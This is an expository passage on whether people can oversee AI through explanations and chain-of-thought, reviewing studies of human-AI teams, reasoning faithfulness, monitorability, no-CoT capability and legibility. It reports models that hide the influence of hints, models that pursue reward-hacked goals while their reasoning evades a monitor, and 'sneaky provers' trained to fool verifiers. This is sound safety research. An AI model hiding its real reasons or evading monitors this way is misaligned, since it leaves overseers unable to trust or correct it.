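*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments on people working with AI, most of which used systems older than today's language models. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by a Hedges' g of 0.23 (roughly the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation). The combination outperformed the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

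A likely reason is that someone who is good at a task can tell when to take advice. A person who is weaker at the task than the system accepts some of its wrong answers and overrules some of its right ones. Overseers of very capable systems will usually be in this position.

The same team has since repeated the exercise for generative AI, which includes language models and image generators. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) describe a pipeline of AI agents that searches for new experiments, extracts their results and updates the totals. By October 2026 it had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduced that loss to 0.20.

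The newer analysis is more favorable to explanations than Bansal's experiments were. People improved more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). But the researchers did not assign explanations to experiments, so the experiments that had them may have differed in other ways, such as using better models or easier tasks. The researchers also did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, and they treat the finding as a hypothesis to test.

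Even if explanations caused the improvement, they may not have made people better at spotting mistakes. They could have led people to trust the AI more, which helps when the AI is stronger than the person, and people did gain more from AI in those cases. To distinguish better judgment from greater trust, researchers would have to report separately how often people accepted right and wrong answers. Vaccaro and colleagues report the benefit of explanations only relative to people working alone, not relative to whichever of the person or the AI performed better alone.

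Experiments in which the person and the AI handled different parts of a task had better results on both comparisons, although this too is only an association.

### When an explanation makes an answer cheaper to check

Some experiments found that explanations helped people and AI do better together than either did alone. Fok and Weld think the explanations in these experiments all let people verify an answer with less effort than solving the problem themselves. In their view, an explanation helps someone decide about an answer only to the extent that it does this.

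Their main example is a maze. A system reports that there is a way through, and the user has to decide whether this is true. Without an explanation, the user must solve the maze or trust the answer. If the system draws its path, the user can skip the slow search and check in a few seconds whether the path crosses a wall.

Even a poor system is useful to someone who recognises all its correct answers and rejects all its wrong ones. In that case, c = 1 and w = 0, and the formula above reduces to a + h(1 − a). Fok and Weld imagine a system that is right only 10 per cent of the time. With its help, someone who is right 80 per cent of the time alone would reach 82 per cent, and someone who is right 50 per cent of the time alone would reach 55 per cent.

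Most explanations in the experiments, unlike a drawn path, don't show whether the answer is right. For example, a system might label a film review positive and highlight its praise for the special effects and the theme. The highlighting may accurately show what influenced the system, but the review goes on to call the film terrible, and a user will only find that out by reading to the end. Highlighting works much better when the question is where Albert Einstein was born and the system marks the words "born in Ulm" in a reliable encyclopedia, because that phrase is enough to confirm the answer.

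An explanation can also expose a system's mistake. If a program diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to distrust the diagnosis. Fok and Weld expect this to help only occasionally. Systems often reach wrong answers for plausible reasons, and a bad reason does not make the answer wrong. The patient may still have cancer, so the doctor has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

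Small changes to a problem can make an explanation useless for checking the answer. If a system's path through the maze crosses a wall, that path fails, but another may work. If the maze has three exits and the question is which is nearest, a path to one of them shows only that the exit can be reached. The user would also need to see the shortest paths to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that showing all three would help and showing one would not, but they had not tested this. Recommending a drug or research plan is often like naming the nearest exit, because it means claiming that one option is better than the alternatives, but the explanation usually covers only the recommended option.

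Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, the person and the system together did no better than the better of the two alone. In three, they did better, but apparently no better than when the person saw only the system's answers and confidence scores. The remaining five were successes, and they were the only results where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the answer. These five included the maze, trivia questions and questions about long texts.

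The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. Because verifiability is a matter of degree, someone could easily call an explanation verifiable because it had worked, without meaning to. A stronger test would have people rate in advance how much time each explanation saves in checking an answer, and then see whether the ratings predict the results.

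Checking also takes knowledge. Anyone can see that a path must not cross a wall, but checking an argument for gentamicin requires knowing which organisms the drug kills. An explanation may therefore make an answer easy for a specialist to verify without helping the physician who needed the advice.

### The next case and the answer at hand

A learner has to handle the next case, perhaps without the teacher, while an overseer has to detect whether the answer at hand is wrong. An explanation that is excellent for one purpose can be nearly useless for the other. Someone who checks the solution to a maze by tracing it knows that it is right but has learned almost nothing about solving mazes. The grandmasters learned to find some of AlphaZero's moves, but the experiment gave them no practice in catching its errors. A puzzle counted as solved if they chose AlphaZero's move, so a player who had learned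 one of the program's mistakes would have scored a point for repeating it.

The experiments on self-explanation also relied on a trustworthy source. The frequent explainers got nearly a third of their explanations wrong but still ended up with a correct understanding, probably because later sentences in a sound textbook conflicted with their mistakes and gave them a chance to notice. A reader who fills the gaps in a false argument gets no such help. Good students assume that a missing step exists and look for it, but an overseer who does the same may supply a reason for a step that has none.

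Understanding does help with oversight when there is no quick check, as the *Coccidioides* cases in the Bay Area showed. But that understanding takes years to acquire, and a system that is useful because it goes beyond what its users know will often give answers they have not learned enough to question.

Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters little so long as the user can verify the answer. They accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can and cannot do, or predict how it will behave on new cases. To decide whether to let a system prescribe for the next thousand patients without a specialist checking each one, a hospital would need to know what the system's recommendations actually depend on.

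## Where a language model's stated reasons come from

MYCIN's trace listed every rule the program had applied but did not explain why the rules were correct. A language model tends to have the opposite defect. It can explain why doctors avoid giving tetracycline to young children, because it was trained on texts that give the reason. But even when it gives a good reason for a recommendation, it may have reached the recommendation in some other way.

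### Reasons written before and after the answer

People often ask a model to explain an answer it has already given. The answer is then part of the text the model is continuing, and the explanation only has to follow plausibly from it. The model can still use numbers it computed while producing the answer, but ordinary training does not specifically reward it for describing those numbers correctly.

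A model can also write its reasoning before its answer, so that the answer can depend on the reasoning. But on an easy question, the network may have effectively determined the answer before it writes anything. The reasoning is then an after-the-fact explanation, even though it appears before the answer.

One way to test whether a model's written reasoning contributes to its answers is to make it answer immediately and compare the scores. If it gets 95 per cent of a set of questions right immediately and 96 per cent after a page of reasoning, the page contributed very little. If its score rises from 5 per cent to 80, it needed the page. Even then, the test does not show that the page describes the considerations that decided the answer.

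*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treats a language model's written reasoning as another intermediate stage in the network's processing, which training shapes to help produce the output. The content of this reasoning depends on how developers trained the model, though it can look like a complete account of the computation because it is in ordinary language.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic compared a model's explanation with part of its actual computation. They had developed a way to trace how features inside a network influence one another to produce an output, and they applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other worked out the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95.

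When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1 and add the tens.

This explanation soundly justifies the answer and teaches arithmetic better than an accurate report would have, but it does not describe the method the researchers found. The network learned to add by predicting text that contained sums, and to explain addition by predicting text in which people explain it. Nothing in that training required its explanation to match its method. The shoppers who gave reasons for choosing among identical stockings also seem to have relied on general beliefs about such choices.

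An overseer who believed the model's explanation would expect it to add 30-digit numbers as reliably as two-digit ones, because carrying works the same way for numbers of any length. Combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit gives no reason to expect this. The tracing method captures only part of a network's computation, so the two-path account is a simplification.

### Hints that change the answer

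Tracing a model's computation takes a lot of work, so most tests of faithfulness use only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers change something in the question, then check whether the answer changes and whether the stated reasons mention what they changed.

In one 2023 test, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on the next question, and their stated reasoning supported that choice on other grounds without mentioning the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length. These models also often used a planted hint without mentioning it.

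A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, and it may choose the hinted answer for other reasons. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, use a calculation that allows for this. Let p₁ be the proportion of attempts that give the hinted answer when the hint is present, and p₀ the proportion when it is absent. Among attempts that give the hinted answer with the hint present, the hint must have influenced a proportion of at least

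R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

If a model chooses A in 20 per cent of attempts without the hint and 80 per cent with it, R is 0.75. If 15 per cent of the A answers given with the hint come with reasoning that mentions the hint's influence, the score is 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.2, out of a maximum of 1. The method scores a large batch of answers as a whole and cannot identify which ones the hint changed.

*Monitoring Monitorability* adds a precaution. The reader of the model's reasoning is always told that the model received the hint, even when it did not. A reader who simply assumes that the hint mattered will therefore do badly. To do well, the reader has to find evidence in the text.

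These tests show that a model's stated reasons can leave out something that changed its answer. But a model can adopt someone else's suggestion without working anything out, and it can often answer such multiple-choice questions without writing out any steps. The tests are therefore weaker evidence about difficult problems, where the model needs its written steps.

### When the answer depends on the reasoning

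Scott Emmons and colleagues objected in 2025 that earlier tests had found written reasoning unreliable because the models did not need it. When a problem is too hard to solve without writing, they argued, the important steps should appear in the text. Bürger and colleagues found only two earlier studies, including Emmons's, in which models had clearly needed their written reasoning. In both, readers always or nearly always detected what they were looking for.

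Bürger's group then looked for exceptions. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small model whose weights are public, had to choose among 10 thyroid conditions using up to 22 facts about each patient. The researchers counted the reasoning as necessary only when the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it. They removed one fact at a time from a case and had the model work through each version up to 2,000 times.

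In the cases where removing the fact made a clear difference, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct answers. An entry called "query on thyroxine", which refers to a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24 per cent. The model almost never used either as a reason in its written reasoning. It often began by restating the patient's details, so the researchers counted a fact only if the model went on to reason from it. The omissions were similar for age and sex in a second set of medical cases, which covered 48 diseases.

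The model could not reach the answer without writing, so it could not have been defending an answer it already had. But it might have needed the text only for other work, such as converting laboratory values into familiar units, and considered the patient's sex at the end.

To test this, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning the model had written for a case that did not mention the patient's sex. They found the point where the answer settled, inserted the patient's sex into the case while keeping the reasoning up to that point fixed, and made the model answer. This produced only about 7 per cent of the full effect, and the same test with the thyroxine entry produced 14 per cent. Most of each fact's influence therefore passed through the written reasoning. The fact changed what the model wrote about other things, but the model almost never gave it as a reason.

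A physician might similarly take one laboratory result more seriously because the patient is a woman. Such an influence may be medically sound, and in this experiment the answers were correct. The researchers also had to assume that any fact with a clear statistical effect was important enough to mention. A model that named all 22 facts every time would get a perfect score without telling the reader which ones affected its answer. The largest model they tested had 31 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the biggest systems.

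The two sets of findings are compatible, because a model can need written steps to reach an answer without needing them for every consideration that affects the answer. Emmons's tests probably looked for something that took many steps to work out. Bürger and colleagues expect written reasoning to reveal any consideration that needs a long enough series of steps, though they have not tested this. If they are right, an overseer can expect to find a long dose calculation in the text, but may not find a slight preference for one diagnosis.

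### Reasoning that follows the question

A planted hint is part of the question, so the model could mention it, but some influences come from training and appear nowhere in the input. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) created such influences deliberately by using reinforcement learning to train pairs of models from the same starting point. In each pair, one model's grader rewarded what the instructions asked for, and the other model's grader rewarded something different.

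In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but the faulty grader rewarded only answers that exceeded it. In another, the model compared two responses that people liked equally, and the grader rewarded it for preferring the one by Google's Gemini to the one by Anthropic's Claude. In the third, the model wrote computer programs and earned a reward only for programs that passed some of the tests and failed at least one.

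The models learned what the faulty graders rewarded. By the end of training, they exceeded the word limit every time. Across the three types of model in the study, they favoured Gemini in at least 93 per cent of comparisons and wrote the rewarded kind of faulty program at least 59 per cent of the time. In the word-limit task, their reasoning was mostly about how to stay within the limit, even when the answer was three times too long. A second language model, which read the reasoning to judge whether the first was pursuing a different goal, flagged only 18 per cent of cases on average.

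Training had changed the answers, but the reasoning was still mostly about the instructions. This resembles the addition example, where the model had learned a method and an explanation separately. The grader scored only the final output, so it did not directly reward text that described that output correctly.

Yan and Hewitt partly corrected the problem by describing the reward to the models. They had a language model compare high-scoring and low-scoring answers and infer what the grader was rewarding, then included its description in the input during training. The real goal began to appear in the models' reasoning, and detection improved by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure. Nobody needs to know the grader's fault in advance, but the method depends on the language model making a good guess from the pattern of rewards.

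The faulty rewards in this study directly contradicted the instructions, which made their effects easy to measure. Most real graders are probably wrong in fewer and subtler ways, so the 18 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary reasoning would reveal a problem.

### Training a model to describe its own processing

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to train faithful reporting directly. This required correct answers about what happens inside a network, which they obtained using existing measurement techniques.

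The researchers asked models three kinds of question. The first was what a particular pattern of internal activity responds to. If the pattern is active for "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The second was how the output would change if someone replaced some of the network's internal values with values from a different input. The third was how the answer would change if someone removed part of the question, such as a hint. This third kind turns the planted-hint test into a training task, in which the model learns to predict the hint's effect instead of being checked for whether it mentions the hint.

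The table gives results on the first kind of question for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B network. The middle column shows how well each description matched a reference description. The last column shows how well descriptions of the network's whole internal state at one point in a text predicted its activity elsewhere. In both columns, a perfect score is 100.

| Source of the description | Individual features | Whole internal states |
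|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after training, with its format aligned beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after training, without that alignment | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Copied from the most similar feature in the training data | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Training nearly doubled the model's score on individual features. The trained model also described its own processing better than a much larger model did, especially on whole internal states. Li and colleagues call this privileged access, meaning a model can learn to explain its own processing more accurately than other models can. They found the same pattern for the other two kinds of question.

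*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) suggests that a model has an advantage in describing its own features because its internal values are already in the format it processes, while another model first needs to translate them. Aligning the larger model's format with the smaller model's raised the larger model's score from 63.9 to 74.1, which supports this explanation. Two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B also described its features about as well as it did. The advantage may therefore come from a compatible format, without anything like a person's ability to reflect on their own thoughts.

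An overseer could use an accurate description whichever explanation is right. A bigger difficulty is that a description like "city names" covers only a small part of the processing, and even many such descriptions might not explain why a model recommended gentamicin. The measurements used as correct answers in training can also be wrong, which could teach a model to repeat their errors. Li and colleagues also had a trained copy of the model describe the unchanged original, so the reporting model differed slightly from the one it described.

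Other researchers have tested explanations by whether they help people predict a model's answers. Suppose a model explains that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to say that penguins can fly. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader. In 2023, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that explanations often led people to wrong predictions, and that more plausible explanations were not more reliable. In 2026, however, Harry Mayne and colleagues found that newer models' explanations helped to predict their answers to altered questions, though some were badly misleading.

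This test suits oversight because it favors information the overseer can use, but it covers only the questions someone thinks to ask. For example, the schoolbook account of addition would predict the model's answers to two-digit sums very well, and its predictions might fail only for much longer numbers.

### Solving problems without written steps

Written reasoning can directly show only the work a model does in writing, and recent models can do much more work without writing it out than earlier ones could. AISI measured this by having models solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网科技, reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, solved problems hard enough to take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes or so. The highest estimate for earlier models in the tests was about 6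 minutes.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor and colleagues add that some have weakened faster than they expected.

An independent estimate points the same way but is less precise. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test on 37 sets of tasks, including mathematics, puzzles, programming and questions about cause and effect. For most of the tasks, the model had to begin its reply with the final answer. The researchers fitted a curve relating its success to the time each task takes a person, which has roughly this form:

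probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ).

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

GPT-6 Astra got at least 98 per cent of the answers right on 10 of the sets, and the collection had too few long tasks to show where its success would fall to half. Fitting the curve to the short-answer tasks alone gave a horizon of about two and a half hours, with almost no useful upper limit. The researchers therefore added 10 imaginary sets of tasks, lasting 2 to 96 hours, and assumed the model would fail them all. This reduced the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, which they say is in line with an AISI estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics alone.

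The exact estimate depends heavily on imaginary sets of tasks that nobody ran. With three of these sets, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, instead of ten, it rises to 43 minutes. The improvement over earlier models is much more certain. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 3 minutes on the same collection. From GPT-5.5 to the newer model, scores rose from 39 to 77 per cent on competition mathematics and from 44 to 100 per cent on questions about cause and effect.

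A time horizon can also make a model seem more reliable than it is. On the curve that gives a horizon of 19 minutes, the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time only on tasks that take a person about a minute and a half. Its ability also varies widely between tasks. It followed chains of ten linked facts perfectly but solved only 31 per cent of the sudoku puzzles.

In a further test, the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each mathematics question, and the model's score rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contained no information about the problem, but they gave the network more positions at which to compute before answering. Text can therefore improve an answer without describing any of the work behind it, so an overseer cannot assume that a page of reasoning reports the important steps just because the model does worse without it.

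### Why newer models need to write less

OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at solving problems without written reasoning. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. It is e raised to the average value of the penalty described earlier, −log p. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

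Pretraining works by reducing this penalty, so a basic way of making models more capable also makes them less dependent on writing. Some changes in network design had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. OpenAI treats both abilities as imperfect indicators of how informative the reasoning is, but expects them to make more capable models harder to monitor.

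GPT-6 Astra's design may explain some of its improvement. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes media reports that the model uses a looped network, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed. A looped network passes its internal values through the same layers several times before producing each token, so it can do more computation per token.

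OpenAI says in its safety documentation for Astra that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind also finds its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, harder to monitor than earlier ones, but says the model's reasoning is still legible and informative.

### What longer reasoning still reveals

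*Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI published before it released GPT-6 Astra, gives the best evidence that written reasoning is worth reading. The researchers had one language model, the monitor, check other models' behaviour for particular properties. They multiplied the proportion of cases with a property that the monitor detected by the proportion of cases without it that the monitor correctly cleared, so random guessing would score 0.25. A monitor given only the written reasoning scored much higher than one given only the actions and final answers.

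Some of their tests used mathematics problems with only a few routes to the solution. If every route uses one of a few theorems, a model that reaches the right answer has presumably used one of them, and the researchers can check whether the reader finds it in the text. In one example, the name of the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about remainders left by division, appears in the reasoning. In another, the model seems to use the theorem, but the text is too vague for the reader to be sure.

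*Monitoring Monitorability* also reports that longer reasoning was generally more informative. Developers can often set how much a model writes before it answers, so they can use a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a large model that reasons briefly. In the tests, a smaller model used this way could match the larger one's ability and reveal more in its reasoning, though it needed more computation overall.

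Detection also improved substantially in many of the tests when the researchers asked a model about its work and gave the reader the new reasoning it wrote in reply, though they describe this result as preliminary. The new reasoning was written after the fact and may not have been faithful, but it still contained useful evidence. Similarly, the surgeons who left out steps when teaching described more of them when an interviewer probed.

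The same study found that reinforcement learning had not made reasoning materially less informative in the models available at the time. Newer models are better at working without writing, but on a task that would take a person several days, a model probably still has to put many of its intermediate results into text, where an overseer can read them. A decision within that task, such as which of two drugs to prefer, might take a specialist only a few minutes, and GPT-6 Astra may be able to make it without writing anything down.

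## Whether a weaker reader can use a stronger model's reasoning

A language model only has to write down what it cannot work out silently, but a weaker reader, whether a person or a smaller model, may need much more written down. Reasoning is legible if such a reader can follow and use it. Legibility is separate from faithfulness, since even an accurate report of a model's reasoning can be impossible to follow.

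### Why rewarding answers leaves out the reader

*Native Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a reward that depends only on the final answer reinforces any reasoning that leads to a correct one. Suppose Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A model asked for the father's age might write "3 × 3 = 9, and 5 × 9 = 45", or just "45". Both solutions earn the same reward. If writing the 9 makes the model more likely to reach 45, training will encourage it. Once the model can reach 45 without writing the 9, that step helps only a reader, and the reward does not depend on the reader. MYCIN's builders similarly left out the reasons for its rules.

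A model may also use a correct method that its reader doesn't know. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of proving that the first n whole numbers add up to n(n + 1)/2. A model might start by defining a generating function, which packs a sequence of numbers into one expression. Many people who would be lost at that point could follow a proof by induction, which checks the formula for n = 1 and then shows that each case follows from the one before.

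Sometimes the text becomes too muddled to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from the heavily trained model as when judging solutions from less heavily trained models.

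Models in public use have shown something similar. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, examined 14 models and found that some, including DeepSeek's R1, often mixed nonsense phrases and random words into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. Claude models were more legible. But *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a research note, reports a rerun of the R1 test with the same code and a different hosting company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30, and no example scored above 5, whereas 29.4 per cent had scored above 7 in the original. Some of the nonsense may therefore have come from the way the first company ran the model.

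### Measuring what a weaker model can do with the text

One way to test legibility is to give a weak model part of a strong model's reasoning and see whether the weak model can finish the problem. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, call the benefit to the weak model "transfer utility". They used competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, and kept only the problems that all the strong models had answered correctly.

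Their weak readers were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B, with about a billion. The researchers gave each reader the problem and the first three sentences of the strong model's reasoning, and had it continue to an answer. They then started it again with the first six sentences, then nine, and so on to the end. Because the solutions varied widely in length, they recorded the reader's accuracy by the percentage of the text it had been given, in steps of 2 per cent.

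First-order transfer utility is the reader's average accuracy over all these points:

first-order = (1/n) Σ a(x).

Here a(x) is the proportion of problems the reader gets right after seeing x per cent of the reasoning, and n is the number of points, normally 50. A high score means the reasoning starts to help early.

Second-order transfer utility measures how evenly the help is spread. For each problem, the researchers find the point where the reader first gives the correct answer. If h(x) is the proportion of solved problems for which this happens at x, then

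second-order = −Σ h(x) log h(x) / log n.

This is the entropy of the first-success points, scaled from 0 (every first success comes at the same point) to 1 (first successes are spread equally over all points). It excludes problems the reader never solves.

Suppose a researcher checks two models' reasoning at only four points, and a reader who solves a problem at one point can still solve it at later points.

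| | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.325 | 0.23 |

With Model A's text, the reader solves 20 per cent of the problems for the first time at the first point, 20 per cent at the second, 40 per cent at the third and 20 per cent at the last. With Model B's, it solves 10 per cent at the first point and the other 90 per cent only at the last, probably because the final part states the answer. The second-order score also detects the opposite pattern, in which the answer comes first. A model that opened every solution with the answer could get a perfect first-order score of 1, but its second-order score would be 0.

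### Accurate models with unhelpful reasoning

Roytburg and colleagues applied these measures to 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models. First-order transfer utility correlated with accuracy at −0.39, so more accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the weak readers less. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked eleventh on transfer. The table shows some of the other models. For length, a rank of 1 means the shortest reasoning.

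| Model | Accuracy | Length rank | First-order rank | Second-order rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 | 10 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 2 | 8 | 1 |

Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking is the clearest exception, since it came third on accuracy and first on transfer. DeepSeek-R1, about equally accurate, came third on transfer. These two models suggest that a capable model need not be hard to follow. The general trend is also less certain than the −0.39 correlation suggests. When calculated from the overall ranks of the 12 models, the correlation is only about −0.17, which could easily be chance with so few models.

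Length correlated more strongly with first-order transfer (0.68) than accuracy did. The models with the most helpful text also repeated themselves and changed course often. But length does not fully explain the ranking, which stayed similar after the researchers adjusted for it, and also when they used only the text before the correct answer first appeared.

Roytburg's group also asked weak models to judge whether pieces of reasoning were correct, since a model that can continue an argument may not be able to check it. Some pieces contained the strong models' own mistakes, and others contained an error that another language model had planted and carried through to the answer. In mathematics, when the weak judge flagged reasoning as wrong, it was right more often for strong models with high first-order transfer. The correlation was 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones, though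 the second fell to 0.48 after adjustment for length.

Tests with planted errors may overstate how well a judge finds natural ones. In GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, the judge scored 0.83 at finding planted errors and 0.47 at finding natural ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For Kimi-K2-Thinking, the scores were 0.93 and 0.80. The natural errors came from problems that most of the models had failed, and not every model failed the same ones, so differences in difficulty may explain part of this gap.

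On the logic puzzles, judges raised fewer false alarms when transfer was high, but they did not find more of the errors. In science, no benefit remained after adjustment for length. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the small judges lacked the facts they needed.

The study covers only models with public weights, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic show users summaries of their leading models' reasoning instead of the full text. Its main readers were very small models. A reader with 7 billion parameters produced similar rankings, but the study did not test human readers. The transfer scores come entirely from correct reasoning. A weak reader might follow a bad argument to a wrong answer as readily as it follows a good one to the right answer, and a high transfer score does not rule this out.

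### Making the weaker model a partner

If legibility means that a weaker model can continue the reasoning, developers can reward this during training. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning partway and rewarded the model if another model could complete it correctly. The method improved accuracy and took fewer training steps, but they did not test whether it made the reasoning easier to read.

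West and colleagues have a stronger "senior" model and a weaker "junior" model write each solution together, with a coin toss before each word to decide which model writes it. They train only the senior, using the solutions that end in a correct answer. If the senior writes something the junior can't continue, the solution will probably fail.

In one test, the senior had learned a special notation for arithmetic that the junior did not use. The notation appeared in 99 per cent of the senior's answers before tandem training, but had disappeared after 20 updates. When the researchers trained the senior alone with the same learning method, it kept the notation, so training with the junior caused the change. In other tests, a senior that wrote in English switched to the junior's language, such as German or Bulgarian.

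The senior's accuracy fell from 39 to 33 per cent over those 20 updates, while the junior's accuracy was 24 per cent. Some of that loss probably came from the simple learning method, because accuracy also fell when the senior trained alone. The experiment used small models and school problems. Dropping an unfamiliar notation is about the easiest way for a writer to help a reader, and the experiment did not test whether a senior would also learn to add a missing reason.

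### Helpful provers, sneaky provers and a small verifier

Kirchner's group at OpenAI had already tried training a model to satisfy a weaker checker. Their method adapts an earlier idea, the prover-verifier game. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining computation. The prover tries to get the verifier to accept correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role.

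Training alternates between the two models. First the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones on problems with known answers. Then the prover learns to convince that verifier. In the next round, the researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data, so a trick that worked once is less likely to work again.

In the version that worked best, the reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role:

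- If V′ is above zero and the solution suits the role, the reward is V′.
- If V′ is above zero and the solution does not suit the role, the reward is −V′.
- If V′ is zero or below, the reward is −1.

A correct solution that scores 0.8 above average therefore gives the helpful prover a reward of 0.8, and an equally convincing wrong one gives it −0.8. The signs are reversed for the sneaky prover.

OpenAI published examples based on the problem about Shawna's father. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna was 9 but gave 5 × 9 as 36. In the third, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, then did the remaining arithmetic correctly and arrived at 75. The third-round mistake is harder to catch because a reader who checks only the multiplication will find nothing wrong.

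How well the method works depends on the gap in computation between the two models. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation made training unstable, perhaps because it was too weak to check anything. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues add that they may not have found the best settings for either size.

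In a test of whether text written for a small model also suits people, 75 people made 15,983 judgements of solutions, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to judge as the original model's, and many more of them were correct. Training against the verifier therefore avoided most of the loss of clarity caused by rewarding correct answers alone, but it did not make the text clearer than it was at the start.

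It also reduced accuracy. The helpful prover improved about half as much as the model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee later put its accuracy at about 60 per cent, compared with 80 for the other model. Kirchner's group called the difference a legibility tax.

### Whether readable reasoning has to cost accuracy

The tax may arise because the prover has to use the same text both to find the answer and to convince the verifier, and the best text for one may be poor for the other. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, separate these tasks, as Kirchner's group had suggested. They first train a solver only to be correct, then train a second model, the translator, to rewrite each solution so that a small verifier can check it.

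On school mathematics, their solver got 57.0 per cent of the answers right, and the translated solutions got 56.9 per cent. A single model trained in their version of the older game got 22.3 per cent. This gap probably exaggerates the benefit of separating the jobs, because the single model had to write its proof without reasoning first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its poor score.

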